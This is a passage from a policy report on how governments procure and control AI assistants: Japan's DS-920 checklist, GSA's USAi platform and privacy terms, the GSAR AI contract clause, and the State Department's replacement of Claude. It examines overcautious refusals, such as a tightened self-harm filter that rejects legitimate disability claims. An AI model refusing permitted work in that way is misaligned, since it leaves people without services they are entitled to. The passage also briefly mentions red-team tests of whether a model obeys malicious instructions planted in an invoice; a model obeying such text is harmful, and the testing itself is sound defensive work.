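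The Chief AI Officer must report likely high-risk projects to the advisory board, which includes outside experts and draws on Japan's AI Safety Institute. The board advises, and the officer makes the final decision on the risk level. Under the guideline, work in sensitive policy areas or work that demands a clear explanation counts as potentially serious. Parliamentary answers seem to fit that description, but it is unclear whether the Digital Agency reported its drafting application to the board.

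DS-920 also includes a procurement checklist of 33 requirements. "Basic" items are mandatory in principle, though planners may adjust them to the project, while others only earn a bidder extra points. Several concern the ability to change models:

| What the supplier should offer | Status |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of each model and its version | Basic |
| A design that makes it easier to change vendor or system | Basic |
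| Measures to reduce the risks of a major model update or migration | Basic |
| Export of saved chats and prompt templates | Extra points |
| A choice or combination of several models | Extra points |
| Rapid recovery after an incident, for example by switching to another model at once | Basic only where the system needs high reliability |

Before a major model update reaches users, the officials who run the system must check its quality, bias, security and cost, taking into account the system's purpose and the cost of the checks. This amounts to a regression test, which is more than Redbox had to undergo according to the published British records. Under the guideline, each ministry decides how many test questions to use and what error rate is acceptable.

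The accompanying contract checklist says that vendors may be unable to guarantee a level of accuracy for the model itself, and suggests contracting for technical help to improve performance instead. If a new version performs worse, a ministry that follows this advice may be entitled to that help but not to a working version.

### Whether ministries could really switch

A supplier can meet the migration requirement largely with documents. The checklist suggests standard interfaces, separate components and an adapter layer that lets one model replace another. As evidence, it suggests material explaining how the supplier would achieve this. None of the examples under that requirement involves an actual migration, so a bidder could meet it without ever having tested its plan.

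Gennai is better placed than a system that meets only the minimum because its users can already choose between two companies' models. But Claude and Nova probably share a cloud, so a failure at AWS could make both unavailable. If only Claude became unavailable, Nova Lite would be a weak replacement for difficult work. The three domestic models on SAKURA would provide a backup made and hosted by other companies if the agency kept them running after the trial, with enough capacity for many more users.

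The agency would also need to test every application with the replacement model. Gennai has more than 40 applications, including tools for legal research and sorting public comments. If the agency kept 50 test questions for each of 40 applications, officials would have 2,000 answers to grade, which would take about 170 hours at five minutes each. A small team could do that in a week or two if the questions and approved answers already existed.

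Agents will make the job harder. In October the agency introduced Agent Chat and GENAI Workbench, where officials can write "skills", which are sets of instructions for an agent. It plans a marketplace for sharing skills across ministries. The September slides describe future agents that chain together dozens or hundreds of steps. A skill that works well with Claude may fail halfway through with Takane, and the official who wrote it may have moved to another post. Under DS-920, ministries are to either restrict agents that act without anyone judging the output or make staff report them before use. It does not require staff to supply test cases with each skill, although test cases would help whoever has to change the model later.

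The government plans to develop a system in fiscal 2027 that chooses a model for each task and can switch to a substitute if a provider fails or withdraws. The Digital Agency could first rehearse a switch by turning off Claude in one ministry for a day, sending its requests to the domestic models on SAKURA, and recording which applications stop working and how many answers officials have to correct.

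## United States: USAi, agency logs and testing by the government

USAi is a government-run platform where US federal agencies can use several companies' models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property, bulk purchasing and shared technology for the federal government, launched it in August 2025. At launch, GSA presented USAi as an "evaluation suite" where agencies could try models before buying them.

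### From free trial to paid service

USAi grew out of GSAi, a chatbot that GSA gave its own staff in March 2025. It now has a chat tool, an API for agencies' own applications, and a console where managers control accounts, track costs and compare models. GSA signs a memorandum with each agency and sets up a separate environment for it, according to GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*.

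Reported counts of the agencies on the platform differ. FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025) reported in December 2025 that USAi had reached more than 20. In its budget request of 3 April 2026, GSA said 15 agencies used it and more were on a waiting list, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026). Some agencies in the December count may have had access without using it. On 11 June, GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, put the number at more than 25.

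Reports of Lynch's talk differ on how many agencies GSA planned to add by the end of 2026. The original report, by MeriTalk (2026), gave 60. A week later, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) gave 16 but cited MeriTalk. The figure of 60 is therefore better supported, although a reporter could have misheard "sixteen" as "sixty". No later count appears to be public.

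GSA stopped offering USAi for free in the autumn. On 2 September, Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* that agencies would pay a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs". In October, GSA wrote on its *Partnerships* page that the trial had ended and that it was still setting the rates. Agencies planning their budgets for the fiscal year that began that month therefore did not know how much USAi would cost.

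GSA also offers alternatives to USAi. Its purchasing page lists Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency until February 2027 and half-price tokens for ChatGPT Enterprise until December 2028. An agency that is happy with Gemini has little financial reason to pay USAi's platform fee as well. Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, argues that USAi saves agencies months of purchasing and security approvals because GSA does the "boring" work, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). The cheap offers also expire, and an agency on USAi can change vendors without signing a new contract.

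The new pricing could also affect testing. Testing a new model properly costs about the same whether 25 agencies use it or 85, so if few agencies pay, GSA may be tempted to spend less on testing. In May, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said GSA was still working out "how big our team needs to be", according to MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027* (2026).

### Models and safety rules

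In November 2025, GSA's *API documentation* listed Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 3.2 and Gemini. A year later, it listed 27 models from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The three models listed with version numbers in 2025 were gone, so an agency that had built an application on one of them had to move it within a year.

The chat tool and the API have different safety rules. GSA adds guardrails and standing instructions to the chat tool, and it publishes some of those instructions. In them, GSA tells the model that it is not an expert in law, procurement or government policy, and that it should quickly redirect requests about "potentially controversial or polarizing topics". This caution is understandable for a general chatbot, but it could get in the way of ordinary government work, such as when a health official needs the arguments for and against a vaccination rule.

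Agencies that use the API are responsible for their own safety rules. GSA runs Azure's standard filter on OpenAI's and xAI's models. The filter checks for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and offers some protection against prompt injection. GSA adds nothing to the safeguards that Google, Anthropic and Meta provide for their models. An agency that switches an application from GPT to Claude therefore loses the Azure filter, even though its code may barely change. GSA advises developers to add their own guardrails and not to rely on standing instructions alone to stop restricted behaviour.

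### The privacy notice, clause by clause

GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, as it stood in April 2026, covers what the platform collects and who may use it. GSA may revise the terms for the paid service.

| Clause | Terms | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Contact information | Name, email address, organisation and time of access | How long GSA keeps it |
| Interaction information | Prompts, answers, uploaded files, web searches, ratings, IP address, location, browser, clicks and API calls | Whether agencies' logs contain all of it |
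| Use by the USAi team | Contact and organisation data, for logins, rate limits, security, misuse monitoring and support | How the team finds misuse without reading prompts |
| Use by each agency | Administrators can read their own agency's logs and use them for its "own purposes" | Which officials become administrators |
| Deletion | Automatic, after a "limited period of time" | How long that period is |
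| Model vendors | No access to prompts, answers or uploaded files | Whether cloud hosts keep copies for abuse monitoring |

If an official uploads a draft budget and asks for a summary with web search turned on, USAi collects the draft's text, file name and word count, the prompt, the summary, and any search query the tool generated. It also collects the official's name, IP address and location.

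GSA writes that its USAi team "does not own or manage" an agency's interaction data, which does not rule out team members seeing it. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, went further in September 2025, saying that GSA has no access to the telemetry of other agencies' users, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025). But the team monitors for prohibited uses, and GSA's *USAi System Rules of Behavior* warns users that "authorized personnel" may monitor and audit everything they enter or receive, without specifying whose personnel. GSA must also receive some aggregate usage data, because Whitman has described a wide gap between heavy and light users across the federal workforce.

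These statements are consistent if agencies hold the text, GSA receives summary figures, and GSA's security staff can look at conversations during an incident. An agency that runs sensitive investigations would want its memorandum with GSA to state these arrangements explicitly.

USAi reaches models through the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Google both makes and hosts Gemini, so for that model the vendor clause's "no access" must depend on Google's contract and internal controls, not on a separation between two companies. Prompts may also stay in a host's cache for five minutes, and agencies can turn this off only on Amazon's service. Anthropic's Fable is not on the November list, possibly because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would conflict with the vendor clause.

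### Auditors, managers and deleted evidence

Auditors can learn much more from this arrangement than they could have from i.AI's Redbox, where even administrators could not open stored prompts. GSA mentions audits by inspectors general, who are agencies' internal watchdogs, and by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. If an inspector general suspects that a contracting officer pasted one bidder's prices into the chat tool to help another bidder, the log could show whether that happened.

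The same log lets managers watch their staff. GSA's *Drive strategic decisions with AI usage insights* advertises a console that tracks "key topics" and how teams handle sensitive information. An agency has good reasons to look for leaks of personal data, but GSA's list of permitted uses is open-ended, and an administrator could also search for employees who asked how to report misconduct or apply for another job. The notice doesn't require administrators to give a reason for a search or keep a record of it, though agencies may have their own rules. Employees who think their manager reads their chats may use a chatbot on their own phones instead, which would leave the agency with no log of those chats.

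Automatic deletion limits this surveillance but also destroys evidence. If the "limited period" were 90 days, and an official used USAi in March to summarise the medical evidence in a disability claim, the log would disappear in June. A claimant who appealed in September could check the summary for a missing diagnosis only if someone had saved it.

GSA makes users responsible for exporting any chat that counts as a federal record. This approach has the same weaknesses as Australia's reliance on user exports. The US National Archives has said that agencies can use some AI without creating records, as Will reported, so it won't always be obvious which chats count.

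An agency could avoid most of this trade-off by copying its logs into its own records system before USAi deletes them. Managers would see only totals, while investigators could read the text after recording a reason. The agency would decide how long to keep the copies, based on its records rules and the time limits for appeals. The privacy notice seems to allow this, since it makes each agency responsible for its interaction data. The agency would have to pay for the storage and protect the copies.

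### What USAi measures

The chat tool can send one prompt to several models so an official can compare the answers, according to GSA's *Experience the best of American SI innovation* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's current term for AI). Someone who knows the work can quickly spot a weak model this way. But the official may try only two or three prompts, and a model that does well on those could still fail on one request in twenty.

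The console supports more systematic tests. *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) describes standard test suites, side-by-side results across vendors, and exports for internal reviews or outside audits. Agencies can also write their own tests and see the USAi team's.

Shive said GSA tells users which models have the highest and lowest bias scores, and that the tests use controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) together with commercial tools. He did not explain how GSA calculates the scores, which makes them hard to interpret. One bias test might give a model identical job applications under different names, and another might ask it to describe the two main political parties. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, so an agency that screens job applications needs to know which test produced the score.

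Usage telemetry records which models staff choose, how much they use them and what that costs, which helps an agency decide whether to pay by use or buy licences. It is weak evidence of quality, because staff may choose a model for its speed or because it comes first in the menu.

Before GSA offers a model on USAi, its safety team tests the model for unsafe output such as hate speech, measures how well it answers questions, and runs a red-teaming exercise. GSA shares test results with agencies, but no scores, test questions or pass marks appear to be public. GSA has also not published the size of the evaluation team. Its 2025 plan included hiring evaluation specialists, and it has since announced that it hired technical staff for USAi and other programmes, but it did not say how many were evaluators.

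Agencies may need permission to test the platform's safeguards, because GSA's rules forbid users to "intentionally bypass, defeat, or test" its filters and safety mechanisms. Government systems normally ban casual attempts to break filters. On a platform meant for evaluation, though, an agency's testers need a clear exemption, because they have to give a model malicious instructions to test whether it resists them.

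GSA says it may remove models that don't meet its standards, but there is no public case of it blocking or removing a model because of a poor test result. It removed Anthropic's models in 2026 over a political dispute and later restored them. The closest case to a blocked model is xAI's Grok, which was missing when USAi launched, a few weeks after it had produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler answers. GSA was still reviewing Grok in September 2025, and by April 2026 it was on the platform. The review may have found problems that xAI then fixed, or the delay may have been about contracts. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether GSA's tests have ever changed its decision about a model.

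### The partnership with NIST

In March 2026 GSA announced that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST that tests advanced models, would help it evaluate models for USAi. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it again in autumn 2026 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Under the partnership, the centre is to supply testing tools, help with hands-on tests in real federal work, and advise GSA on methods, including how to choose benchmarks and interpret their scores. GSA and NIST plan to write guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use for their own assessments.

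The tests in real work would be the most valuable part of the American partnership. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar expertise, but neither published record for Redbox shows that the institute's findings reached the people who ran the tool. The American partnership puts the government's specialists in direct contact with the team that chooses models for dozens of agencies. They could, for example, help GSA test whether a model follows malicious instructions in a supplier's invoice, which a general benchmark is unlikely to cover.

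The announcement contains no schedule, staffing figures or commitment to publish results, and it doesn't give the centre power to block a model. By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public results from the partnership. Whitman's plan of September 2025 had already promised joint tests with NIST and the government's cybersecurity agency.

In the meantime, the centre has worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, on a benchmark that is not for USAi. Scale released the benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models often identified a possible harmful use and still answered the question.

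Scale keeps the questions private so that companies can't train their models on them. GSA would have a similar reason to keep some of USAi's test questions secret. But Scale described its method and published overall results, and GSA could do the same.

### How many prompts a test needs

GSA tells developers to rerun their tests whenever they switch models but doesn't say how many prompts to use. Small tests can easily miss a serious decline. Suppose the old version of an agency's model reveals personal data in response to 4% of the prompts that try to extract it, and the new version does so for 7%. Over 10,000 such prompts, the update would cause about 300 more failures.

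The agency doesn't know the true rates and has to estimate them from a sample. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and it will accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each version gets its own random sample of prompts, the standard formula for the number of prompts per version, n, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ (0.07 − 0.04)²

n = 7.84 × 0.1035 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 900

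The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle term reflects how much the measured rates vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference the agency wants to detect, so detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts.

With 200 prompts per version, the agency should expect about 8 failures from the old version and 14 from the new one, but chance alone often produces a gap of six. The standard error of the difference is √(0.1035 ÷ 200), or about 2.3 percentage points. To be significant, the measured gap must be at least 1.96 times that, or about 4.5 points, which is more than the true 3-point increase in the failure rate. The test will therefore miss the increase about three times in four.

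| Prompts per version | Expected failures, old version | Expected failures, new version | Gap needed for significance | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 14 | About 9 | 26% |
| 400 | 16 | 28 | About 13 | 46% |
| 900 | 36 | 63 | About 19 | 80% |

USAi allows three chat requests per second for each key, so the larger test's 1,800 prompts could go through in ten minutes. Grading the answers would take far longer: at five minutes each, one person would need 150 hours. If GSA graded 900 answers from each of its 27 models by hand, it would need about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. A second model could do most of the grading, but people would have to check a sample of its marks.

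The agency can sometimes use fewer prompts by giving both versions the same ones and looking only at those where the results differ. In the best case, the new version fails on every prompt the old one failed on, plus another 3% of all prompts. About 260 prompts would then be enough, because they would produce around eight new failures and no improvements, and even six with no improvements would be unlikely by chance. But a new model usually fixes some old faults while adding others. If the two versions' failures were unrelated, the agency would again need about 900 prompts.

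Few small agencies have 900 realistic prompts for one risk, which is a good argument for a shared platform. If 25 agencies each contributed 40 prompts, GSA would have 1,000 and could run them once on each new model for everyone. GSA can't simply collect the prompts from agencies' logs, because each agency's data is kept separate. Agencies could write artificial examples based on their own work, or run a common test privately and send GSA only the number of failures. Whitman's plan mentions that agencies could share lessons and data through USAi if they asked for it.

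## United States: the draft contract clause on language models

While building USAi, GSA also wrote a standard contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for companies that supply language models to the federal government. GSAR is GSA's purchasing regulation. GSA published a first draft on 6 March 2026, a heavily revised draft on 17 June, and the final text at the end of September. The clause is a good test of how much control a government can get by contract, because few customers have as much bargaining power as the US government.

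The final clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a departure from existing rules that GSA can put into effect immediately. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the deviation remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. Contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

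The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that GSA intends the clause for the government-wide contracts it manages. An agency that rents a model under its own contract would have to negotiate similar terms itself.

### The March and June drafts side by side

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to any contract for AI capabilities. In June, GSA narrowed it to contracts under which a language model would process government data, and exempted models embedded in common products such as word processors. Two law firms describe the main changes, Venable in *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) and Crowell & Moring in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, quotes much of the June text in its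 objections, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Use of government data | Only to perform or support the contract, or as the government approves in writing; no training | No training; vendors keep ownership of their own pre-existing material |
| Logs | Tools for detailed processing records; any human access logged and visible to the government | Controls that keep staff from viewing data in normal operation; audit logs that omit the data itself |
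| Documentation | List of AI systems within 30 days of award; tests, known biases and decision logic on request | List of models within 120 days of starting work, unless the contract sets another date; trade secrets exempt |
| Planned changes | 30 days' notice of changes to the disclosed systems or to suppliers | 30 days' notice before adding, replacing or materially changing a model or supplier |
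| Changes that make a model worse | Notice within 7 days of identifying them | Notice within 7 days of identifying them |
| Security incidents | Report confirmed or suspected incidents within 72 hours; keep evidence for 90 days | Report incidents within 72 hours; keep evidence for 90 days |
| Refusals and usage policies | Use for "any lawful Government purpose"; no refusals based on the vendor's discretionary policies | Use for the contract's purposes, limited to commercially available features |
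| Portability | Export of all data, including conversations, in open formats | Export in open or standard formats, with tools to help migration |
| Shutdown | Data deleted; vendor pays decommissioning costs if the agency terminates over "unbiased AI" rules | Data deleted; vendor pays, up to a cap, only if it fails to fix the problem after written notice |

An audit log that omits government data protects privacy, but an inspector can't use it to see what the model told an official. To preserve that record, the agency would need to export the conversations or keep its own copies.

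Both drafts also conflicted with abuse monitoring. The March text allowed a vendor's staff to look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. Anthropic would probably have needed the contracting officer's written permission to apply its 30-day retention rule for Fable and Mythos, which lets reviewers open flagged content. In August, the Coalition asked GSA whether the June version prohibited human review for safety and abuse. The final clause lets companies that provide hosting, support, security and similar services access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A vendor could argue that abuse monitoring is necessary, and an agency could disagree, so they should settle this before signing.

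GSA also dropped a ban on foreign AI systems and components, which would have excluded Mistral's models. In the June draft, it instead told contractors to maximise their use of models that US companies develop and operate.

### What "any lawful Government purpose" would have changed

AI companies' usage policies forbid some things that the law allows. A vendor might, for example, ban customers from using its model to profile named individuals from their social media posts, even where an agency has legal authority to do so. The March draft would have weakened such a limit in three ways.

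First, the clause would have overridden any conflicting vendor terms, so the usage policy would no longer have bound the agency. Second, it would have given the agency an irrevocable licence for the length of the contract, making it hard for the vendor to withdraw access over a lawful use it disliked. Third, it would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. A filter that blocked the profiling request would therefore have put the contractor in breach, unless some law required the filter.

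However, GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain their models or alter their weights. A model trained to refuse the request could presumably have kept refusing it, while a vendor that enforced the same policy with a filter would have had to switch the filter off. This would have given vendors a reason to move their restrictions into training, where agencies can't adjust them.

The agency and contractor could also revise the licence by mutual agreement for each order. A frontier provider might have used this to keep its limits, but a small reseller would have had little leverage.

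One argument for the licence is that Congress and the courts decide what officials may do, and a company's terms of service should not add further prohibitions. Another is practical: a tax agency that builds its fraud checks around a model needs to know that a new usage policy won't stop them in the middle of the filing season. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) discusses the draft in the context of the government's public break with Anthropic, which followed the company's dispute with the Pentagon over "all lawful purposes". But GSA later dated its first draft to January, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), so the wording may be older than the break.

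The civil liberties objection is that a lawful use can still be harmful. For example, US agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a language model could help turn such records into readable profiles of thousands of protesters. A vendor's refusal is one of the few checks on this that the executive branch doesn't control. It is a weak check, though, because a company can change its policy at any time and another company may accept the work. Clearer legal limits would protect people better, but until legislators write them, removing the vendors' limits leaves people with less protection.

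Safety is another reason for a narrower licence. A government laboratory may need detailed answers about toxins, but that doesn't justify removing the filter on such answers for every official who drafts letters. Under the June wording, the laboratory could describe its toxicology work in the order and ask the vendor to lift the filter for that work alone.

GSA attributed the June revision to comments on the first draft, but it does not appear to have said specifically why it dropped "any lawful" use. Industry pressure is the most likely explanation. Companies had already persuaded GSA to extend the comment period and leave the clause out of the next Schedule update, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). Venable called the new licence "much-improved".

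The contract could still override a vendor's usage policy, because the June and final versions of the clause also take precedence over conflicting vendor terms. If an order named profiling individuals as its purpose, the agency could argue that the contract overrode the vendor's ban on profiling. The vendor's surest protection is to decline such an order.

### Suppliers who don't control the model

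Many federal agencies buy AI from a reseller or an integrator, a company that builds a service around someone else's model. The Coalition argued that GSA had written several terms as if the contractor owned and ran the model. An integrator can document its own instructions and search settings, but it can't inspect the model's training, stop a cloud host from reviewing prompts, or give notice of a change that the model's maker hasn't announced.

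In June, GSA offered contractors two ways to pass on these duties. They could put the relevant terms into their contracts with each supplier or get a signed statement that the supplier had complied. The Coalition replied that the large model makers won't negotiate their standard terms and don't sign such statements for individual customers. It suggested that GSA itself negotiate with the frontier providers and publish a list of those that accept government terms.

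That seems the best solution. The suppliers' objection is partly self-interested, and a company that profits from reselling a model should bear some of the risk. But making a reseller liable for Anthropic's retraining decisions gives the agency somebody to blame but no influence over Anthropic. GSA could bargain for many agencies at once.

The problem is worse for open-weight models, because their developers may not know who has downloaded them. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called these developers' duties unworkable. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also criticized the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

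GSA largely accepted that argument. Under the final clause, contractors have to pass its terms only to subcontractors that handle government data. They must use "best efforts" to vet those companies and must report material violations within 72 hours, whereas the June draft required them to report any known breach. Contractors also don't have to pass down the rules on foreign control for fully open models, whose makers publish their training data and code. Open-weight models aren't exempt, which could complicate an agency's backup plans, since most of the models it could download and run itself are only open-weight. Some of the earlier commenters welcomed the final text but still worried about how it would work, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026).

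### A worked example: a retirement and a new refusal

Suppose a benefits agency has bought an assistant from an integrator, which runs it on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic announced on 30 September that it would retire that model on 30 November. It recommended Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement.

The March draft would have required the integrator to make a reasonable effort to provide the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days before the old one was removed. The overlap would have had to start by 31 October. The minimum for a "minor" version was 15 days, but the draft did not define the difference between minor and major. The June draft would have required the integrator to give written notice by 31 October and make reasonable efforts on the change of version.

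*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that the final clause keeps the 30- and 15-day periods but has a separate rule for models that a third party retires. The integrator must pass on the third party's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor model as soon as it is available. If the agency's contract had already included this rule, the agency would have heard by 7 October, 54 days before the retirement. That is longer than the 30 days' notice in the June draft. But if Anthropic had given only two weeks' notice, the agency would have got about one week.

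None of the versions appears to give the agency a right to keep the old model. If Sonnet 5.5 dropped medical evidence from its summaries, the agency could reject the new model but would still lose Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November.

Now suppose the model stays the same but its vendor tightens a self-harm filter. The assistant handles 5,000 disability claims a month and used to refuse 10 of them. It now refuses 150, mostly because the claims mention suicide attempts.

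The agency might get no notice if a vendor made its filter stricter. The seven-day rule covers changes that increase bias, weaken safeguards or degrade performance, and the vendor could say that a stricter filter strengthens its safeguards. The agency would have to argue that refusing legitimate claims degrades performance. Even if it won, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem, so the notice could arrive weeks after the change. The June rule on 30 days' notice of material changes to the model might have helped, but a change to a filter outside the model may not count.

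Under either draft, the agency could export its conversations and count the refusals before and after the change as evidence. If the vendor did give notice, the notice would have to describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor had evaluated it and any negative effects, but the vendor would not have to hand over the filter itself.

The March draft offered the strongest remedy, because the new refusals might have breached its ban on discretionary refusals. That ban was the term vendors had most reason to oppose, and it dealt most directly with an overcautious filter. Under both drafts, the agency could also suspend the assistant until the vendor fixed its performance, but that would leave staff without the tool. The agency could recover decommissioning costs under the special rule on "unbiased AI" only if the filter also breached the unbiased AI principles, although ordinary contract remedies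 might still apply.

The final clause lets GSA suspend a model at any time, even without a performance problem. It also caps a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the contractor would pay at most $500,000, even if moving to a new system cost the agency more.

### What a contract can secure

A contract is more useful for controlling logs than for the other three powers over an assistant. It can give the agency ownership of its prompts and answers and the right to export them, and it can bar the vendor from using them for anything else. The final clause also protects "government usage context", its term for records that reveal how the government works even if they contain no prompts. For example, if requests from a sanctions office tripled one week, someone with the usage figures might guess that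 an announcement was coming.

Deletion is harder to verify. When a contract ends, the contractor has to delete the agency's data, including fine-tuned models, search indexes and backups, and document that it has done so. The agency has to rely on that document because it can't search the vendor's machines for remaining copies. It has more control over conversations that it stores on its own systems and sends to the vendor only for processing.

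A contract can also give an agency more time before a model changes, but it can't require the model's maker to keep it running unless the maker agrees. To guarantee that a model stays available, an agency needs a copy of the weights and the machines to run them.

Control over safety rules is even more limited. A vendor can promise to remove a filter or allow a use that its policy normally bans. But a contract term alone can't stop a trained model from refusing requests; someone with access to the weights has to retrain it.

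Testing depends on contract terms and technical access. GSA reserved the right, in both the March draft and the final text, to run its own automated tests on the system as configured for government users. The tests would therefore cover the system's filters and standing instructions as well as the model. The March draft also allowed the government to keep its test questions secret.

The contractor has to supply a way to run the tests. The March version required it to provide the tools, but the final version requires only best efforts. Even for agents, the required record of intermediate steps covers only what the system already logs, and GSA concedes that this is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The agency also needs its own test cases, and Zava says an evaluation window is no use without them. Zava recommends trying the testing interface during the pilot, when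 the agency can still back out if it doesn't work.

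## United States: the State Department changes StateChat's model in March 2026

GSA wrote its clause mainly for cases where a vendor or its supplier changes a model. In March 2026, the State Department replaced the model behind StateChat, its internal assistant, because President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic, the model's maker. Anthropic had not withdrawn or altered anything, so requiring vendors to give notice would not have given the department any more time.

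### StateChat and the platform behind it

State Department staff use StateChat to summarise, draft and translate text. Much of this work supports diplomatic cables, the formal reports that diplomats send from their posts. Staff wrote an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. The fund, which pays for technology projects across the federal government, put $18.2 million into the department's work on generative AI.

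StateChat grew from 150 testers in 2024 to more than 62,000 users by June 2026, as Smith (2026) reported in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*. It accepts "sensitive but unclassified" material, and the department spent about a year getting the security authorisation for this. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), the authorisation let the team connect StateChat to cables, SharePoint files and internal reports. The platform also supports more than 120 projects that staff have built, including crisis-management tools, so removing a model from it can affect these projects as well as the chat.

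In June 2025, a department cable announced that StateChat would go beyond drafting and pick foreign service officers for the panels that decide promotions, according to The Star's *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff* (2025). A reader can check a summary against the original, but it is harder to notice that a different model would have picked different panel members.

The evidence that StateChat saves time comes mostly from its users. In a survey in August and September 2025, 90% of regular users said it saved time. The survey was opt-in, and the department warned against drawing statistical inferences from it. The survey also took place before the model changed, so it can't show whether the replacement was worse.

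### The dispute over lawful use

StateChat lost its model because of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military and surveillance uses of Claude. In autumn 2025, the two began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its policy for military customers already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

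Anthropic believed, based on its training and testing of Claude, that the model was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

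The Pentagon objected to a supplier trying to "insert itself into the chain of command" by limiting the military's lawful use of an important tool, according to a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A commander might then have to wait for an executive's permission during an operation. Anthropic said it had proposed contract language disclaiming any such role, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

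The main disagreement is over who should judge whether a model is reliable enough for a lawful job. Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails, but the military, unlike Anthropic, answers to elected leaders for the consequences. The two sides also disagree about whether current law limits surveillance enough. However, the Pentagon's fear of a veto seems exaggerated, because Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its policy there.

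Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case, declined to settle that policy question. Everyone involved, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude and find another vendor, which would not have affected StateChat.

### The directive and the switch

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". About an hour later, Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and its main purchasing schedule the same day.

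The State Department moved StateChat from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to an internal document described in Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*. A department spokesperson said Claude was no longer available on its generative AI platform, "in line with the president's direction to cancel Anthropic contracts". Employees with custom assistants running on Claude had to move to another approved tool by 6 March, a week after the directive.

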